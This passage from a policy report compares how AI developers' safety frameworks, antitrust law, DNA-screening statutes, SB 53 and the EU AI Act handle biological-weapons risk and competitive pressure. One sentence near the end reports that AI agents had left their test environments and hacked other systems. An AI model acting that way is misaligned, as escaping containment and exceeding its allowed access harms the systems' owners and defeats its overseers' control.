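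Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of what rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

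Since 2024, a footnote in Anthropic's previous policy had allowed it to take other developers' actions into account when applying safeguards. Anthropic therefore slightly overstates how strict that policy was when it writes that safeguards were required regardless of what others did. Critics who remember an unconditional promise to pause are also describing the 2023 policy better than the one Anthropic replaced. The rewrite made the dependence on rivals central to the policy.

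In April 2026, after readers had asked for clarification, Anthropic added in version 3.1 of its policy that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. This is useful as a statement of intent, but any company is free to pause. The old promise mattered because it required Anthropic to pause under specified conditions.

### What version 3.4 requires for biological weapons

In early December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as its current policy. That version has one threshold for known biological and chemical weapons and another for new ones.

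| Threshold | What Anthropic will do whatever rivals do | What it recommends to the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Known weapons:** the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights |
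| **New weapons:** the model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon as destructive as COVID-19 or worse | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats | Make a similar argument that also covers well-funded and well-staffed attackers, probably with security close to the fourth of RAND's five levels |

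Anthropic's new policy is firmer on known weapons than the one it replaced. The 2024 footnote would have let Anthropic lower its ASL-3 safeguards in response to a careless rival. Version 3.4 has no such exception, so Anthropic would have to change the policy before weakening those safeguards for that reason. Anthropic also expects to meet its own industry recommendation continuously, although it does not guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

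Anthropic's policy has weakened at the threshold for new weapons. Version 2.2 set a somewhat different threshold, for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme. Anthropic expected such models to need a higher standard, ASL-4, for both deployment and security, but it never defined that standard. It now promises wider use of ASL-3-strength protections, which it originally designed to stop attackers with modest resources. Version 3.4 lists four kinds of danger, and new weapons are the only one for which Anthropic doesn't say how closely it expects to follow its own advice to the industry.

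The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to quietly use rivals as a justification. If Anthropic finds that industry-wide AI risk is high, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with competitors' in its next Risk Report. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, what good would come of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Finally, it must acknowledge that the total risk is significant, even if its own share is small.

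The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a Risk Report. If the argument about rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. This requirement is a real obstacle, because the people closest to a launch cannot use the argument on their own. But the policy sets no level of total risk at which the board and the trust must refuse.

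### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic's remaining promises about competitors are in Appendix A of the policy. Unlike the 2024 footnote, they describe when rivals' behaviour would make Anthropic do more, rather than less.

If Anthropic is clearly ahead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can end the delay sooner if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

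If all relevant competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and will delay its own models until it can.

If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. But it writes that in this case "we will not necessarily delay AI development and deployment".

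The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automating AI research, not by any biological capability. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to produce still faster progress.

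A model that could replace a world-leading weapons specialist but not Anthropic's research staff would cross the more serious of the two biological thresholds, yet Appendix A would not require any delay. This would hold even if Anthropic were a year ahead of everyone else, or if every competitor had better biological safeguards. Only the promise to adopt a rival's better safeguard applies to such a model, and Anthropic can fulfill that promise after launch.

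Anthropic's commitment to delay has another gap, even for highly capable models. If Anthropic and two competitors are weeks apart and only one competitor lacks strong safeguards, Anthropic is not committed to delaying, because it is not clearly ahead and not all of its competitors are careful. This is probably the most likely situation, given how close the leading American companies are.

The condition that all competitors have strong measures is hard to meet. If each of five rivals independently had an 80% chance of providing strong evidence of its safeguards, the chance that all five would do so would be about 33%. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. Secrecy about biological safeguards makes this worse, because even a careful rival may not have published enough evidence to meet the condition.

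Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, and the release pause that Eadicicco reported in November 2026 was one of them. Nothing in Appendix A appears to have required it. The pause shows that Anthropic will sometimes do more than it has promised, but because it was voluntary, Anthropic can also decide when to end it.

### OpenAI's clause on marginal risk

OpenAI included a section on marginal risk in the version of its Preparedness Framework that it published in April 2025. It covers a rival that develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Such a model could raise the danger to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would prevent less harm. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

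- It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is changing its requirements.
- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which applied even if a rival was only on track to pass a threshold and did not require Anthropic to remain safer than that rival. OpenAI cannot rely on a rumour about an unreleased model or copy the least careful company.

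However, the clause undoes part of the protection in OpenAI's thresholds. A rival's new model can reduce the safeguards OpenAI has to apply to a High model, even though it can't change whether the model counts as High.

OpenAI could also find it easy to remain more protective than the rival. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the hazardous prompts in SecureBio's benchmark. If a model that permissive reached High capability, OpenAI could refuse twice as many and still let through nearly nine in ten. Any stricter limit would have to come from the requirement not to meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI judges what counts as meaningful.

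OpenAI is not known to have used the clause for biology. It would have had to announce the change, and in November 2026 it still gave GPT-6.2 Astra the safeguards for a High model. By then, several open-weight models had refused fewer than half of SecureBio's prompts. Either OpenAI did not think those models had reached High capability, or it chose not to use the clause. The clause may not last in its present form, since OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework in August 2026.

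### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind reserved broader discretion in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It did not promise to announce a decision not to adopt them, or to remain safer than the least careful rival. Its written policy gives Google more freedom than OpenAI has, though Google has since added biological safeguards to several models.

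Meta's framework of the same month did not need a separate clause about rivals, because their releases could affect whether a model crossed the threshold. Meta promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. It judged uniqueness against existing tools and resources, with no fixed baseline year. Once a competitor has released a similar model with weak safeguards, Meta's model may no longer be unique. A company that reasoned this way would never have to announce that it had relaxed a safeguard, because its model would not have crossed the threshold.

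In its August 2025 framework, xAI instead set a numerical target that its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the requests it has decided to restrict. A fixed target has the advantage of not changing when a rival does less, but xAI chooses the requests. SecureBio used its own set and found that Grok 4.7 answered about 20% of the hazardous prompts in late 2026. This doesn't prove that xAI missed its target, but it does show how much the result depends on which requests are chosen.

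Each company's policy depends partly on what its rivals do. Google may do less if others do less, and OpenAI may do less if one High-capability rival does. Anthropic will do more with its most advanced models if all of its competitors do. If every company expects the others to be careful, these clauses give none of them a reason to do less. But if one important company is careless, Google and OpenAI can both justify doing less, and Anthropic no longer has to match the companies that remain careful.

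A promise that depends on rivals can be at least as strong as an unconditional one. In the two-company example that opened this account of competition, a company that promised to wait whatever happened could end up with 1 while its rival took 8. If both could make a binding promise to wait as long as the other did, both would get 6. The clauses fall short of this because they aren't binding and most of them specify when a company may do less, but not when it must do more.

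### How small additions become a large risk

The argument from marginal risk can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result for everyone. In an example with invented figures, five companies have equally capable models, and each has promised to keep its own model's risk of causing a biological catastrophe below 1% a year. One company breaks its promise and releases its model with weak safeguards, which creates a yearly risk of 2%.

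The other four consider relaxing their safeguards too. Each of their relaxed models would also create a 2% risk if it were the only one on the market, so releasing it would break the original promise. But most of the attackers who might use it can already use the first company's model, so each relaxed model adds only 0.3 percentage points of risk.

The four companies replace the old promise with a new test, under which a model may add no more than 0.5 points. All four pass, and the total risk becomes:

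2% + (4 × 0.3%) = 3.2%

The four companies that followed the new rule account for 1.2 points of this, more than a third, though nothing any of them did looked large by itself.

The company that started the problem can now pass the test as well. If it withdrew its model, attackers would turn to the other four, which together create a risk of 2.9% (2% for one model and 0.3 points for each of the other three). The risk would fall by only 0.3 points, which is less than a tenth of the total, and the same would be true if a government shut that company down. Every company can now say truthfully that it would achieve little by stopping alone.

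Anthropic's 2023 policy would have stopped the first of the four from following the careless company. It excluded other companies' models from the comparison, so a relaxed model would have counted as a 2% risk and failed. The emergency exception would not have applied, because the careless company was not a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 footnote was written for almost exactly this case and would have let Anthropic relax its safeguards.

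Version 3.4 treats known and new weapons differently. For known weapons, Anthropic would have to keep its ASL-3 protections. If Anthropic then added almost no risk and the other three companies still relaxed their protections, the total risk would be 2.9% rather than 3.2%. For new weapons, Anthropic could decline to go beyond ASL-3-strength protections on the ground that its contribution to the risk was small. It would need approval from the board and the trust, and would have to publicly describe the total risk as well as its own 0.3 points. That disclosure might embarrass Anthropic into stopping, but the policy would not forbid the release.

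OpenAI's conditions would interrupt the process at several points. OpenAI would have to confirm that the first company's safeguards were weak, which takes time and prevents it from relaxing its own in advance. It would also have to decide whether 0.3 percentage points is a meaningful increase. On any ordinary reading it is, because it raises a 2% risk of catastrophe by 15%. A company that had adopted a limit of 0.5 points could decide otherwise.

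The requirement to be safer than the rival would have less effect. OpenAI could meet it with a model that created a 1.9% risk on its own, and the total risk would hardly change. The duty to announce the decision would expose OpenAI to criticism, but it would also show the next company that another respected developer had relaxed its safeguards.

A better test would be to consider what would happen if every company in the same position made the same choice. In the example, the four companies would together add 1.2 points, so all of them would fail a 0.5-point limit. Neither developer's policy contains such a test. A company could adopt one without waiting for its rivals, but it might lose customers to less careful companies.

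### Was the 2026 rewrite a mistake?

One argument for Anthropic's rewritten policy is that it is more honest. A promise to pause means little if the company would abandon it once keeping it became too difficult, and governments may put off regulation if they believe companies will stop on their own. Anthropic now says openly which safeguards it cannot promise alone. It has also committed to describing in its Risk Reports where its current measures fall short of what it recommends to the industry. Outsiders can use that information, whereas the old policy left the higher safeguards largely undefined.

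Anthropic's argument about collective action has some merit too. If the most careful developer stopped and the others continued, attackers would soon have equally capable models with weaker safeguards. The careful developer would have fewer customers, less money for research and perhaps less influence on policy. Its pause would still remove one dangerous model from the market, but the benefit would shrink as the others caught up.

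The new policy may also make it easier for staff to admit that a model has crossed a threshold. When crossing it could mean stopping work, they had a strong reason to interpret ambiguous tests favourably. That reason is weaker if the consequence is broader classifiers and advice to policymakers.

The evidence is mixed on whether the February rewrite removed the temptation to keep a model below the threshold. According to the policy's record of changes, Anthropic reworded the threshold for new weapons on 26 May 2026, shortly before it launched Claude Fable 5. If the temptation were gone, one would expect less effort to change the threshold three months after the rewrite, especially so close to a launch.

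Anthropic also lost some trust by making the change. Employees, customers and officials had reason to treat the 2023 promise as important, and Anthropic replaced it before reaching the higher levels, where it would have been hardest to keep. People who relied on the old policy must now wonder whether the remaining promises will last any longer. The damage extends beyond Anthropic because, as GovAI notes, such frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

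A more practical objection is that the policy no longer specifies what would make Anthropic stop because of biological risks. Staff who believe a model is too dangerous to release can no longer point to a rule. They have to persuade their leaders to pause, and those leaders can see what rivals are about to launch. Anthropic may choose to do more than its policy requires, but that would hardly reassure Mowshowitz, who considers even Anthropic's standard of safety far too low.

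Anthropic's experience supports this objection. When it explained the rewrite, Anthropic said the old policy had made it develop better classifiers, because it had to meet the ASL-3 standard before deploying a model that needed it. The company now relies partly on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. It promises to try not to make a goal easier merely because it has failed to reach it. Missing a goal may embarrass the company, but it does not delay a launch.

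Other companies can also use the rewrite as an excuse. Anthropic said its original policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. If its strict promise had that much influence, withdrawing it may influence rivals too. A rival's board could reasonably ask why it should accept a costly delay when the industry's best-known advocate of safety has declined to promise one.

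The case for the rewrite is much stronger for security against the most capable states than for classifiers and limits on access. No company can easily protect its weights from those states on its own, so it makes sense for a promise about that level of security to depend on help from governments. A company can introduce classifiers and limits on access without that help. Anthropic wrote that it had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", and it later released Fable 5 with most of biology blocked, which had little effect on customers outside biology.

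Amodei argued in November 2026 that the danger of biological misuse depends on which safeguards developers choose and how they test them. Anthropic could therefore have kept an unconditional promise to withhold any model that crosses the new-weapons threshold from the public until its classifiers and access controls could stop a skilled team, and made only the most demanding security requirements depend on what other developers do. It could still have sold the model for everything except the dangerous parts of biology, so the promise would have cost far less than the general pause it gave up.

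## Can joint action or law take safeguards out of the competition?

When a company makes a promise alone, its rivals can gain an advantage by doing less. A joint rule could remove that advantage, but only if it binds every developer whose model could give dangerous help, someone checks compliance, and developers lose more than they gain by breaking it. In the two-company example, a large enough penalty made both companies wait. By December 2026, companies and governments had tried several kinds of joint rule for AI models, and the European Union's came closest to meeting these conditions.

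### Cooperation through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the main permanent channel between rival developers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members in late 2025 as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI was not a member, and neither were Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai, whose models refused at most about a third of the hazardous prompts in SecureBio's benchmark.

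In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities of concern. Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works. The Forum also has a group on AI and biology, which, according to the Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream*, aims to build a shared understanding of how attacks might happen, how to test models and which safeguards help, and to develop common approaches to capability thresholds. The Forum publishes this work only after experts have reviewed it, because it could inform an attacker or draw attention to a dangerous idea.

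Sharing information can improve safeguards even without penalties, since a warning about a user can reach other companies before that user does. Anthropic, for example, passed on what it had learned about the platform that used another company's model for requests Claude would refuse. But a warning helps only if the receiving company wants to act. The Forum cannot fine a member that ignores one, and the public would probably never find out.

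Rivals can also test each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models. Felstead notes that because these models were already on sale, the exercise could not catch faults before launch. Cross-testing would also suit biology, where outsiders could not tell how OpenAI's o4-mini would have performed in Anthropic's planning study.

### What competition law allows

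The two companies in the example would both gain from an agreement to wait, but it could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But they usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without weighing their benefits, and an agreement to delay a product looks like a restriction of output.

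Felstead applies the law to a scheme for coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and on similar models. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models, until adequate precautions are in place. The legal risk depends on how the companies come to pause.

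| Version of the scheme | Why a company pauses | Legal risk, in Felstead's view |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | It decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | It has a contract with its rivals | Considerable, and a court might condemn the contract without weighing its benefits |
| Mutual auditor | It has a contract with an auditor that tests every company's models | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
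| Legal requirement | A law orders it to | None |

Anthropic's release pause of November 2026 bound only Anthropic, so it raised little legal risk but left every rival free to continue. A pause that bound several companies might lead to court cases against them.

Most other cooperation on biology is legally safer. Felstead thinks that joint testing and sharing incident reports would be unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most of it. Sharing release dates is riskier, because companies that know each other's plans can compete less hard without making an agreement. Biological warnings raise the same problem, because a developer that tells its rivals an unreleased model has crossed a threshold also tells them that a stronger product may be coming.

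Even a weak antitrust case can deter cooperation, since an investigation is expensive and private parties can sue for triple damages. Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what the law permits. But companies also have commercial reasons to avoid making commitments with their rivals, so clearer law might produce less cooperation than its supporters hope.

Felstead proposes three remedies. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which puts joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses for companies that register a project. The act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product, so Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses tied to a demonstrated risk. Companies would have to agree on such a pause through a transparent process, with a time limit and a way to review the decision.

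Alternatively, Congress could copy the exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would protect exchanges of "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk". That wording would suit warnings about misuse, but it does not clearly cover an agreement to hold back a product.

The quickest remedy is for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and to include a safe harbour for AI safety research in the new ones. But guidelines don't stop private lawsuits, and a later administration can change them.

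The exception for pauses would do the most to remove the penalty for waiting, but it would also be the easiest to abuse. Dominant companies could use a shared safety concern as an excuse to delay an expensive launch or keep prices up. An outside reviewer would need to confirm that the danger was real and that the pause ended when the safeguards were ready.

Agreeing on safeguards may carry less antitrust risk than agreeing on launch dates. If developers adopted the shared definition of dangerous biological content that Marshall and colleagues want, each could still launch as soon as its own classifier met the standard. Such an agreement looks more like setting a technical standard, which the 1993 act already subjects to the rule of reason when a recognised standards body does it.

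### The June 2026 letter on DNA screening

AI developers have found it easiest to cooperate on rules that bind other companies. In a letter published on 3 June 2026, the heads of competing AI companies asked Congress to make DNA suppliers screen their orders. The signatories included Altman, Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*), as well as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer (Quartz, 2026). Two policy groups, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter.

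The signatories wanted screening requirements to cover both companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA and manufacturers of the machines that make them. These companies would have to check each request for dangerous sequences and verify that the customer was legitimate. Sellers would also keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that screening had missed, even if no single order looked suspicious. According to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), knowing that an order is traceable should itself deter misuse. The signatories called the evidence on present-day risk "genuinely mixed" and wrote that support for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI.

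Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA already screen voluntarily, and they formed an international consortium to do so in 2009. But the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) warned in a letter of 24 June that not all providers may screen customers thoroughly or keep records of past orders. Like careful AI developers, careful suppliers pay for checks that competitors can skip. A legal duty would remove that disadvantage. Leaders of synthetic DNA companies also signed the letter, a fact that the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) calls crucial.

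The AI companies had less to lose from DNA screening, which doesn't delay a model, reveal how its classifiers work or drive away its users. It also affects Anthropic's competitive position no more than OpenAI's. It may reduce the pressure on all of them, since a request that gets past a classifier is less dangerous if the user can't obtain the material. The companies may be sincere, but their agreement on DNA screening is weak evidence that they would accept equally strict duties themselves.

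Screening deserves their support anyway, because it applies whichever model an attacker has used, including an open-weight model with its refusals removed. In the invented example from the comparison of safeguards, an attempted attack had a 6% chance of success with an unprotected closed model and 3% with the best open one. If screening stopped half of all attempts, these figures would fall to 3% and 1.5%. Screening would not stop someone who already had a dangerous pathogen, and an American law would not reach every foreign supplier.

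RAND reached a similar view in August 2026, when it proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. They include protecting sensitive biological data and tools, restricting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse and preparing public health services, which RAND also regards as a deterrent (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). The proposal's lead author, Steph Guerra, wanted a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches" and thought AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

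In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require sellers to screen both orders and customers, but California acted faster.

### California's AB 1864

California's AB 1864 became law on 30 September 2026 and, as an ordinary statute, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA, and manufacturers of laboratory machines that produce them, to follow a 2024 federal screening framework and publicly declare that they do. The law applies to companies that produce in California and to outside companies that sell or deliver there. According to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026), the maximum penalty is $5,000 for each day a violation continues.

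The federal framework requires suppliers to screen orders, verify customers who request worrying sequences, report orders that may be illegitimate, keep records and protect their data. The Biden administration created it, and President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on the first day of his second term. California has therefore given the force of law to a federal standard that had lost its original legal basis. The bill turns what the framework says a supplier "should" do into a requirement, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026).

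The bill met little resistance. The Assembly first passed it by 78 votes to 0, and the committee had received no opposition by its hearing in June. Anthropic already supported it. On 9 September, after the legislature had passed the bill, OpenAI endorsed it along with three other California bills. OpenAI said it had reconsidered some of the four because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

In the June version, only California's attorney general could sue a company that broke the rules, and the maximum penalty was $1,000 a day. The maximum in the final version comes to about $1.8 million over a year, a serious cost for a small supplier. But the law will work only if the state looks for violations, because a company's public declaration doesn't show that its screening works.

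AB 1864 places no duty on AI developers. Rep. Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, complained in September that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction" (Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* (2026)). By then, such blocking was no longer entirely voluntary in California or the European Union.

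### Laws that enforce a company's own policy

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the California law that most directly concerns developers. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025) describes it as focused mostly on developers of very large models. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, takes much the same approach.

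| Law | In force | Duty on biological risk | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| AI Act (European Union) | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Assess and reduce the risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

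Under SB 53, a large developer must publish how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with biological weapons. It must summarise its assessment when it releases a new frontier model, report serious incidents to the state, and not make materially false statements about the risks. A developer that breaks its published commitments can face legal action, but the law sets no minimum standard for the safeguards.

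Both states turned down a stricter rule. In 2024, Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, but it was not in the version Hochul agreed to sign. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defends the choice of transparency at that time. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear or how best to test for them, so detailed rules could have created pointless work while missing the real danger.

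OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its published framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of the safety framework it maintains under European rules. The second and third of its three tiers for biological risk match the High and Critical thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework almost word for word. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, but it decides what is acceptable through a "holistic judgment". The law therefore adds a penalty for breaking OpenAI's existing promise but still lets OpenAI set the standard.

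A developer can also lower the standard it is held to, because SB 53 lets it change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. A company that relaxed its safeguards because of a rival could therefore obey the law by rewriting its framework first. Making promises enforceable may even discourage developers from making ambitious ones, because a vague framework is harder to violate.

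Anthropic had an eleven-month gap in its classifiers on contractor platforms, which overlapped with SB 53's first months. The gap's legality would depend on whether Anthropic's published framework had promised classifiers for contractors. Anthropic probably would not have had to report the gap promptly, because SB 53's definition of a reportable incident mostly covers events that have already caused harm.

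California has announced no penalty over biological safeguards, and New York's law is not yet in force. The penalties are also small compared with the gains from an early launch. If launching a major release early earned a company $50 million, even a guaranteed fine of $1 million would hardly affect the decision. The company may care more about publicity, or the risk that a proven violation would help someone sue it, than about the fine.

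### The European Union's demand for mitigation

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks as well as describe their methods. They must also test their models, report serious incidents and protect the weights. These duties apply to any such model on the European market, wherever the developer is based, and open-weight models this capable are not exempt.

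A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can comply. Every signatory must examine certain risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. A signatory defines risk tiers in advance, decides what level of risk is acceptable, and may go ahead only if its model stays within that level. It also gives regulators a report on the model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the act still applies to it.

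The European system therefore requires adequate safeguards in principle, but lets each signatory judge first what is adequate. Unlike SB 53, it also lets a regulator, the European Commission, dispute that judgement. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The maximum fine for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion. In the two-company example, a fine of that size could plausibly reverse the incentive to rush, provided the companies expected the Commission to impose it.

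That expectation is still untested in biology. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. The cases concerned AI agents that had left their test environments and hacked other systems. If the Commission acts, other developers will learn how strictly it intends to judge a company's safeguards under the same rules that cover biological risk.

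### Access before release in the United States

The US government has relied mainly on voluntary testing. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the administration before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements with the center's predecessor in 2024.

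An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) notes that the order explicitly disclaims any licensing requirement. The order also doesn't require developers to test for biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that Amodei welcomed the order but wanted it to make testing mandatory for biological weapons and three other dangers.

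Thirty days would be enough for some useful biological tests. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days, including the retest after repairs. But the 2025 wet-lab trial ran for about eight weeks, so the government could not repeat it in 30 days.

The order is voluntary, but the government has other ways to put pressure on a developer. Lawfare's article argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, citing the export-control directive that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and OpenAI's initial limits on GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Such intervention can stop a release faster than a lawsuit, but it is a poor way to remove competitive pressure because a developer can't know in advance which safeguards would satisfy the government or whether its rivals must meet the same standard. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to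 release information about the testing framework in early November.

On 29 September, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is his preferred name for AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord includes xAI, which was not in the Frontier Model Forum a year earlier, but no foreign developer. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the companies accepted internal controls, audits and board oversight. Outside audits could expose a company that neglected its biological safeguards, a check that most earlier joint promises lacked.

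But the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering making the commitments binding. Until it does, a signatory that fails an audit risks embarrassment but no fixed penalty.

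### Amodei's proposals for binding rules

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough and compared frontier AI to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. He proposed mandatory testing by a qualified third party for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers grow faster.

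A government agency could run the tests itself, or license and inspect private testers. The government could block the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to secure their weights and promptly report safety incidents in these areas.

Requiring outside approval before a model can be sold comes closest of the proposals to changing developers' incentives on biological misuse. A developer would gain nothing by rushing to launch before an outsider had found its safeguards adequate, and its domestic rivals would have to meet the same test. Companies would also no longer decide alone how long testing should take. The requirement would still depend heavily on whether testers could measure biological risk well enough to withstand a legal challenge. A law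 would therefore be easier to apply if it followed the precautionary rule and required the developer to show that its safeguards worked.

In November, Amodei outlined broader legislation based on five principles. Besides risk assessments and outside testing, he wanted evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI builds better AI, and rules on the general pace of development. Under his plan, the government could stop risky training as well as releases, and a company might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

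The waiting period mainly concerns automated AI research, though it might also give safeguard teams time to catch up. The power to stop training matters for biology because someone can steal a dangerous model before its release. Embedded evaluators could make the rules easier to enforce by catching failures that a company has not published. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei says the White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry.

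### OpenAI's position and the charge of regulatory capture

OpenAI also wants binding national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company's chief global affairs officer called for common testing, independent assessment and clear rules on reporting incidents. OpenAI supports SB 53 and the RAISE Act and hopes that matching state laws will create a national standard for Congress to adopt, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Lehane also wants governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. Unlike Amodei in June, he does not ask for a government veto over individual releases.

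Lehane would limit the rules to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems", and he warns against turning them into a policy on open-weight models. This limit would protect small developers from heavy costs, but it suits biological risk poorly, because a model well behind the leaders could still give a novice dangerous help. A rule for biology should therefore cover any model above a fixed level of ability, even if many better models exist. Amodei's computing threshold has a related weakness, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

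David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means regulation that serves the companies it should control. Axios had predicted in June that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

The charge has some merit. Anthropic already runs the strictest biological filters among the leading developers, so a law requiring strong filters would cost it less than it would cost its rivals. Outside testing is also a heavier burden for new companies than for established ones, since a small developer might struggle to pay for a wet-lab trial that Anthropic could easily afford. And a company that helps to write the tests may favour the methods it already uses.

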